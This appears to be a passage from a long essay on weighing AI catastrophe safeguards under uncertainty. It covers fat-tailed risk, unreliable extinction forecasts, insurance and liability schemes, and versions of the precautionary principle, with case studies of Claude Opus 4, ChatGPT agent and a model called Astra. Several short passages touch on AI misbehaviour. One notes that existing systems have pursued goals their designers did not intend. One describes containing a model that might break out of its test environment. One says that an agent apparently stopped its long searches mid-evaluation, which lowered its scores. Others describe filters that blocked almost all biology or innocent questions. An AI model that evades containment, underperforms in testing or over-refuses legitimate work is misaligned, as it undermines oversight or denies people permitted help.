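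Companies are unlikely to spend that much voluntarily. Jones describes the race between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company expects the others to keep racing no matter what it does. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research.

### When the worst cases dominate

Jones puts a fixed value on the worst case, but some calculations have no worst case. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster 100 times less likely. The expected yearly losses are $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, which add up to about $11 million. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only ten times less likely, every size adds another $10 million, and the total grows without limit.

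A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme. Both of these distributions have fat tails, but only the second has a tail fat enough to make the expected loss infinite.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that not knowing how widely outcomes vary can be a reason to assign extreme outcomes a higher probability. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Any amount of data leaves some chance that it is much wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths produces a distribution with fat tails.

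Weitzman combines this with the fact that an extra dollar is worth more to people as they become poorer. If y is the size of a collapse in consumption on a logarithmic scale, the probability of that collapse falls roughly as 1/yᵐ, where m grows with the amount of evidence. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises as e^(ηy), where η measures how much people dislike risk. An exponential eventually outgrows any power of y, so the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" means society should give up almost anything today to secure that unit.

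Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, so he capped the loss by assigning a value to civilisation. He found that how much people should give up to protect it depended heavily on that value. If civilisation is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of losing it, but only 33% if it is worth 100 years. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the other catastrophes the theorem might apply to, though he thought climate change more worrying.

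Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that people regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. People who did would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny its chance of hitting the Earth, and nobody behaves like that. He also points out that a terrible outcome should not affect a policy that could not prevent it.

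He suggests a practical check, using the example of a building code for earthquakes. Planners first work out how far from a fault to build if they ignore earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes included. They can stop once the distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the rarest earthquakes are determining the decision. A developer could similarly add worse and worse disasters to its threat model and see whether its choice of safeguards changes.

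Capping the loss makes it finite, but it may still be huge. If each of the world's 8 billion people is worth $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of extinction were above 1 in 400 million. Almost any story about extinction can meet that threshold, because nobody can show that such a small probability is too high.

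Justifying a safeguard by a tiny chance of preventing an enormous harm raises the same problem as Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. One reply is that safeguards also have a tiny chance of causing enormous harm. Blocking a biologist might prevent the discovery that would have stopped a pandemic, and slowing one developer might let a more reckless one take the lead. An analyst who counts every remote benefit has to count these remote harms too, and the safeguard's expected value could then be positive or negative. The case for a safeguard is therefore very weak if it rests entirely on a one-in-400-million chance.

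### Whether anyone can supply the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify any particular estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike by combining physics with records of small ones, but no comparable theory predicts how AI will develop or how well people will control it.

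That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38%. The participants could earn money by persuading each other and spent months trying, but few changed their minds.

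A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything they predicted, but one never gave a figure below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to reveal the difference under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

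Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of political legitimacy. A government that restricts open-weight models takes something from people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the restriction, so it owes them an explanation. They accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. A developer could therefore buy a $100 million safeguard on a hunch, but a regulator would need better grounds to require every developer to buy one.

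Weitzman, by contrast, thinks that the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the more seriously people should take the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a made-up number cannot justify a burdensome restriction. But a lack of good estimates does not make the risk small, and it also weakens their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

### Deciding without an agreed number

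A wide range of estimates matters only if the break-even probability falls inside it. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median superforecaster's estimate is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the median AI expert's is about 1 in 2,600. The table compares these with the break-even probabilities of three imaginary safeguards against an $80 quadrillion loss.

| Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability per year | Worth it by whose estimate? |
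|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Half | 1 in 400 million | Both |
| $100 million | One-millionth | 1 in 800 | Neither |
| $1 trillion | A tenth | 1 in 8,000 | AI experts only |

Unreliable forecasts matter most for the third safeguard, which might be a long pause in AI development. For the first, the superforecasters' figure could be almost 20,000 times too high without changing the answer. The first two safeguards cost the same and differ only in how well they work, so the main uncertainty is their effectiveness rather than the probability of doom. A developer choosing between safeguards against the same failure can compare how much risk each removes per dollar, because the probability and the loss cancel out.

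If the break-even probability falls inside the range of expert estimates, averaging them may not help much. Suppose half the experts say 1 in 100 and the other half say 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, but the geometric mean, which gives each power of ten equal weight, is 1 in 10,000. If the break-even probability is 1 in 5,000, the safeguard is worth having by the ordinary average but not by the geometric mean. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating an expected loss, but here it comes almost entirely from the more worried experts, so the decision depends on whether they deserve half the weight.

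Forecasters can build a relevant track record on individual steps of a threat model. Experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices with AI models would do in Active Site's laboratory trial, so their next forecast of uplift deserves a little less trust. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones, which people can check. Good forecasts of each step would narrow the range of plausible odds, but there is no track record for the last step, from a capable novice to an actual attack.

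Another approach, robust choice, is to look for a safeguard that performs reasonably well across the whole range of odds, unlike maximin reasoning, which is based only on the worst case. Suppose the failure that the safeguard targets would cost $1 trillion, and its chance of happening in a given year could be either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100. The table shows each option's cost plus the expected loss that remains.

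| Option | Total if the chance is 1 in 100,000 | Total if the chance is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Monitoring, which costs $100 million and removes half the risk | $105 million | $5.1 billion |
| A pause, which costs $5 billion and removes 90% of the risk | About $5 billion | $6 billion |

Monitoring is the best option if the risk is high, and costs only $95 million more than doing nothing if the risk is low. Choosing either of the other options could be a mistake costing nearly $5 billion.

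Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Monitoring would fail the second test unless it had enough everyday benefits to cover its cost. Fire insurance would fail it too, because it is a bad deal for anyone whose house cannot burn. The test makes more sense for rules governments impose on unwilling people than for precautions a developer takes at its own expense.

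Robust choice still requires someone to justify the ends of the range. If the chance could be as high as 1 in 10, the pause would be about $35 billion better than monitoring at that end, and monitoring would no longer be the safe compromise.

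## Using insurers and liability to price the risk

One way to get a more careful estimate of an unprecedented risk is to ask an insurer, who will lose money if the estimate is too low. Insurers have often covered events with little or no record. Weil (2026) points out in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that they covered satellite launches before they had any history of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. An insurer can set a price it is willing to accept without knowing the exact probability of a loss, and it can charge more when the evidence is thin.

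### How insurers price events without a record

Insurers often start by describing a possible event, estimating the damage and working out which of their policies would have to pay. Experts can then adjust the price for each customer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that covers US reactors, inspects each site and can add a surcharge based on what it finds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that the pool's ratings of plants correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings, so the inspections seem to detect real differences between plants.

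Insurers also limit what a mistake can cost them. A cap sets the most a policy will pay, and an exclusion removes a whole cause of loss. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, take a share of the rest. If an insurer sells a $100 million policy and passes 80% of it to reinsurers, it can lose at most $20 million, however bad the disaster. These limits keep the insurer solvent, but they also mean that the price it charges doesn't reflect losses above the cap.

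Dividing a premium by the coverage also overstates the insurer's estimate of the chance of a full payout, because insurers typically aim to pay out only 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. If a $100 million policy costs $8 million a year and the insurer expects to pay out half of that, its expected claims are $4 million a year, equivalent to a 1 in 25 chance of a full payout each year. The premium may also include an extra charge for not knowing the odds, in which case the insurer's best guess is lower still.

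Even so, the risk estimate implied by a price can be more accurate than an official one. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers were assuming a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's 1975 reactor study had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers' figure is also close to the NRC's first precursor estimate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about once in 435. The insurers may have been right partly because they charge extra for uncertainty.

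Insurers do much worse with disasters they have not thought of. Life insurers include pandemics in their models and came through Covid-19 fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. An AI premium would have the same weakness as a safety case, since neither properly accounts for a route to harm that nobody has listed.

### Nuclear power and terrorism

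In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. An accident could be enormous, nobody could predict how likely one was, and there were very few reactors to share the cost. Insurers pooled their capital but could offer only $60 million of cover. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the federal government and capped the industry's liability at the total (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the federal money by requiring every reactor owner to help pay for an accident at any reactor. By 1982 the industry's own funds exceeded $560 million, which effectively ended the federal cover for large plants.

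Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16.3 billion. Congress decides whether to provide more. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say it assures victims of compensation. The Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion.

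The average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22% of the $500 million limit, so insurers that expect to at least break even must think the chance of a full payout is below about 1 in 450 a year. But they would charge the same whether they expected the worst accident to cost $1 billion or $100 billion, because they would pay $500 million either way. No American accident has exceeded this first layer of coverage. The largest, at Three Mile Island, cost the insurance pools about $71 million.

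Before September 11, 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover. The danger to O'Hare had almost certainly not grown that much, so at least one of the two prices was a very poor measure of it.

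Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. After a very costly attack, each insurer pays claims up to a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest. The act caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. If the industry's losses stay below a set level, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later premiums.

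*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites official reviews which found that the programme had strengthened the private market. Insurers will evidently accept a risk they understand poorly if someone else covers the worst losses. It is less clear whether they have learned to estimate that risk, since underwriters still say they are very uncertain about their terrorism models.

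### Making insurers estimate AI catastrophes

Carpenter and colleagues want the US government to apply one part of the terrorism programme to AI. Every year, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes an attack that has never happened and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

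The Treasury supplies the exact location, the types of building affected and the assumptions about the cloud failure. Insurers estimate the total loss and how much of it they, other insurers and the government would each pay. A statistical contractor combines the answers, so the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The estimated loss from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

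In an AI version, the government would write the catastrophe scenarios and insurers would estimate the losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts tend to infer future risks only from past experience, so they never list many possible disasters, let alone assign them probabilities. An annual exercise would make them consider disasters without precedent. It could also show which safeguards would be useful. For example, if most of the loss in a scenario came from a cloud provider staying offline for a week, faster recovery would be worth paying for.

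The numbers would supply only part of a break-even calculation, because the terrorism exercise estimates an event's cost but not its likelihood. Insured losses can also be far below total losses, as they were on September 11. The estimates would probably be best where an AI catastrophe causes familiar damage, such as a port closure, because insurers already know what that costs.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, making it much harder to estimate than one attack in Virginia. They reply that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001, and that nobody will know what is feasible without trying. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful unless insurers also have to estimate how likely each scenario is.

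### Weil's case for mandatory insurance

An insurer would lose nothing if its answer in Carpenter's exercise were wrong. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants insurers to back their estimates with their own capital. He is responding to proposals, including a bill in the US House of Representatives, for AI developers to hire licensed private auditors to check their safety. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

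Suppose a developer has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. An auditor that wrongly calls the developer safe keeps its fee and perhaps loses some reputation. An insurer that makes the same mistake might charge $2 million for a policy that will cost it $10 million a year on average. Weil gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they had to pay when buildings burned down.

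Under his plan, every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, tasks that don't require much knowledge of AI. Insurers would base their premiums on things they can observe before any loss, such as a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer deploys it. They would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, giving developers a reason to be open. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

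Weil limits this claim to what he calls the "insurable layer". If a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, an insurer with a $500 million policy loses only $500 million, so its price won't reflect the other $999.5 billion. For extreme risks, he would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as nuclear reactor owners do.

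Gabriel Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he agreed that he was partly worried that a catastrophe would be far worse for the world than for the company that caused it. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe, of which the developer and its insurers could have paid only $100 billion. The victims' expected unrecoverable loss is $900 billion / 1,000, or $900 million. A court could add that sum to the $10 million, so that the developer pays for the risk of catastrophe after smaller incidents, while it still has the money.

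However, the court would have to estimate the 1 in 1,000, which is also the least certain number in a precursor analysis of AI incidents. If the court chose 1 in 100,000, the extra damages would be only $9 million. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) predicts that such estimates would be ad hoc and highly variable, and that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures. It points to a traditional alternative, with the government as the insurer of last resort, but the government would also need an estimate if it charged for that cover.

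### What insurers have done about AI

Many insurers have been preparing to exclude AI. The insurance data company Verisk has published three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use these exclusions, though in July nobody knew how many would do so.

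In April, the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff told EconoFact (2026) that most insurers had not excluded AI and that few claims had arisen. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes after a loss. Some British insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, called for more nuance.

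These exclusions are weak evidence that AI is dangerous. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to insurers finding AI risks too broad, diverse and obscure to price, which could happen whether the true risk was high or low.

Specialist cover for AI risk is growing. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London now cover losses from chatbot errors. LawAI names start-ups that help insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated cover, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Some AI companies have bought cover for their agents and joined efforts to write safety standards linked to insurance. An insurer can enforce such a standard by refusing to cover anyone who doesn't meet it. Cyber insurers already do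 this with multi-factor authentication, and Trout suggests AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection.

Little of this cover would apply to a catastrophe. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few of them might offer developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover if the government required it, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects the market would fail to provide cover much above $500 million. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on matters such as incident data and catastrophe models.

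### Where the price stops being informative

Even limits in the billions would be tiny compared with the worst losses. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, one eight-hundredth of the Covid-19 loss. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose raising more money through catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but can lose them their whole investment if a specified disaster happens. Investors would still have to price an event with no historical record.

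Claims may also arrive all at once, because many businesses rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are unrelated, the total will almost never exceed $20 million. If every customer uses the same model and a single flaw causes all 1,000 claims together once a century, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has to pay $1 billion at once.

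A developer has little reason to insure against damage it could never pay for, since the catastrophe would bankrupt it anyway. Weil and Trout therefore both want the law to require insurance. If the law is loosely written, the largest companies could get around it by using a captive, an insurer they own, so that no outsider's money is at risk. Trout would ban captives and require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. He hopes they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did for some of their risks.

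Weil expects competition to keep prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little bears the loss. But when the insured event is rare, that loss may come too late to correct the price. An insurer that charges a tenth of the right price for a 1 in 100 yearly risk has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and can meanwhile take customers from more careful rivals. A single mutual would face less pressure to underprice.

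An accurate price may not make developers safer either. Insurance makes an accident cheaper for the company that causes it, so insurers reduce harm only if their inspections and conditions more than make up for this. The evidence that they do is mixed. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer, cites insurers that enforced safety codes and lobbied for airbags, but also critics who found insurers encouraging box-ticking and helping customers hide information.

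Cyber insurance premiums depend heavily on a company's size and sector because insurers struggle to measure the quality of its security. Trout accepts that AI insurers may have the same difficulty, but argues that premiums that rise with the scale of a developer's operations would at least discourage it from deploying models too widely. Such premiums would give the developer no reason to choose one safeguard over another.

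## Acting on precaution before the evidence is in

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for deciding how to respond to a threat of serious harm before anyone has proved it. The rules vary greatly in how much they demand. An insurer that can't price a catastrophe can decline to cover it, but a developer with a finished model can't avoid such a decision, because holding the model back also has consequences.

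### Three versions of the principle

In a 2002 comparison of American and European regulation, Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers distinguished three versions of the precautionary principle. The mildest is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments adopted a version of it as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration at the United Nations' 1992 Earth Summit. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

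Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, a critic could not reject bioweapon filters merely because no chatbot-assisted attack has ever happened. The critic could still argue that the filters cost too much or don't work.

A stronger version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty justifies action. Under this version, if a model's test results are close to a danger threshold, the developer should install filters without waiting for proof. Because anyone can make up a frightening scenario, someone then has to decide how much evidence is enough to justify acting.

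The most demanding version of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, takes this position. Taken literally, this rule would ban general-purpose models, because Anthropic could release one only after showing that it would not help anyone make a biological weapon.

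### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Releasing an AI model without filters might help someone start a pandemic, adding filters might block the biologist who would have found a vaccine, and holding the model back might delay many treatments. Nobody can prove that any of these choices is safe, so a rule that requires such proof forbids all three.

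Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of precaution because they notice some risks much more than others. They can easily picture a terrorist with a chatbot, but they can't identify the patients who would have been helped by a drug that nobody discovered. The precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people have applied it to one side of the decision.

His objection does little to weaken the Rio version, which covers only cost-effective measures and doesn't require proof of safety. Defenders of stronger versions have to explain which risks trigger the rule.

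### When to guard against the worst case

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the precautionary principle to certain situations. He starts from maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Following John Rawls, he considers maximin reasonable when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the outcomes have to be realistic, which excludes threats such as an alien invasion.

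Bioweapon filters arguably meet the first and third conditions, since nobody has reliable odds of an attack and a pandemic would be unacceptable. Whether they meet the second depends on how much ordinary use they block. Anthropic's newer classifiers blocked 0.05% of ordinary requests, which most people would readily give up. The filter on Claude Fable 5 at its launch blocked almost all biology, which might matter a great deal to a patient waiting for a new drug.

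Maximin also handles imperfect safeguards badly. A filter that stops 99% of attackers leaves the worst case unchanged, because the remaining 1% could still cause a pandemic. The same is true if attackers can switch to an open-weight model. Strictly applied, maximin would favour only measures that make the catastrophe impossible. Recommending a filter means counting a lower chance of catastrophe as a benefit, which requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid.

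In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson uses maximin to argue for regulating AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise odds. He also thinks people can estimate the risk from AI by splitting it into steps that have precedents: AI already exceeds human ability in some narrow fields, existing systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

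The first part of this reply is convincing, because lacking a probability estimate is no reason to do nothing. The second part is weaker, because an analogy with extinct animals gives little idea whether the last step has a probability of 1% or 50%. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that its harm to innovation outweighs its benefits. That is sensible, but it requires policymakers to weigh uncertain harms and benefits, which maximin was meant to make unnecessary.

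The philosopher Daniel Steel keeps the precautionary principle general but requires precautions to be proportionate. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he divides proportionality into two tests. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if no less costly precaution would also satisfy the rule.

Suppose the rule is to act against any scientifically plausible route to a catastrophe, such as a chatbot guiding a novice through making a virus. A precaution fails the consistency test if it creates a comparably plausible route to a catastrophe. A narrow filter that blocks this guidance is much less likely to lead to one, because a blocked biologist can usually ask a colleague or use another tool. A ban on all AI in biology might well fail the test, because it could seriously slow the response to a natural pandemic.

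This largely answers Sunstein's objection, since the rule no longer forbids everything as long as people apply the same standard of evidence to the threat and the safeguard. The efficiency test would also have favoured Anthropic's retrained biology classifier over the original, provided the retrained one catches dangerous requests equally well.

Sunstein accepts some forms of precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes a principle for catastrophic harm and develops it in stages. At a minimum, regulators should take account of the expected loss from a catastrophe, even if it is very unlikely. They may also pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If they cannot assign probabilities, it may be reasonable to eliminate the worst case. At every stage, they should consider what the precaution costs and what risks it creates.

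A filter that costs $100 million a year and is expected to prevent $80 million of harm fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. A society willing to pay a 50% premium for protection against catastrophe would spend up to $120 million on the filter, so it would accept it but reject a pause that cost $5 billion for the same benefit.

Gardiner, Steel and Sunstein would probably all accept a narrow, cheap bioweapon filter. The choice among their rules matters most for expensive safeguards, where the rules are more likely to conflict. AI developers have mostly invoked precaution without naming any of these rules, but their decisions show what they meant by it.

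### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included the bioweapon classifiers and more than 100 security controls meant mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. A model is a very large file, so the limit gives staff more time to notice a theft.

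Anthropic had evidence that Claude Opus 4 was more dangerous than its predecessors. It did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on test tasks related to weapons, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. But Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use such weapons, which was the threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on.

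In such cases, Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless presented the decision as a voluntary step ahead of need. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to put extra protections on its next top model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, so that it could have them ready in time and start finding their faults. Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under the older protections, so it did not treat every doubt as a reason to act.

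Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, make a far more destructive weapon.

The drawbacks were fairly small. Anthropic expected the classifiers to need moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate questions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also reserved the right to switch the protections off if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

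Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet. Eight days before the launch, it amended a footnote about which thieves the standard had to stop, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

A month later, an outside review by Ho and Berg (2025), *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the tests that eight AI companies used. It concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in taking precautions because the danger was plausible.

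Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Active Site's laboratory trial of models from that period was too small to tell. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 had been "well below" the level at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but the 2025 decision was about novices.

The wish to start early has held up better. By August 2026, when Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, it had been running and improving its classifiers for over a year. But despite the announced precaution, the contractor platforms had gone without classifiers for the first eleven months, and according to The Next Web, many of the vendors that vetted contractors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

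### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code. The company treated the product as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed test results. The agent scored higher than at least 80% of experts with doctorates on questions about tacit knowledge, but below the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On questions that did not depend on searching, it did about as well as o3.

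OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that could add months of work and thousands of dollars in expenses for a moderately experienced attacker, and a beginner would still need practical skills.

Some of the doubt came from the tests themselves. Partway through SecureBio's work, the agent apparently stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds. This lowered its scores, so a poor result under those conditions could not rule out much.

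OpenAI gave a reason that Anthropic had not emphasised. OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. A company that waited for a dramatic improvement might never see one, even as many small improvements took its models past the threshold. This is a good argument for acting near the threshold, but a company can't use it to decide which model should be the first to trigger the safeguards.

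The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. OpenAI still released the product, so the safeguards mainly burdened users whose innocent questions looked dangerous. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

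*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the product as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI's framework also calls for strong security around a High model, but an online commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, objects that this standard is so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it.

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025 and again treated the reasoning version as High without definitive evidence. Treating a model as High doesn't show that its safeguards work, and the weapons advice that the Wall Street Journal later found in ChatGPT's answers is a reason to doubt that they worked well.

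### Astra

The decision about Astra in August 2026 was more expensive, and its outcome was clearer. On August 7, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model can qualify as Critical by exploiting unknown flaws, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

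OpenAI had strong early results and expert opinions, but had not finished testing. It acted at once because a Critical model is dangerous inside the company as well as after release. A bioweapon filter can wait until the public gets access, but a model that might break out of its test environment needs containment while it is being tested for that ability.

The company therefore restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety research first. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28, but some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. The attack on Hugging Face also prompted many of these measures, so it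 is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the doubt about Astra.

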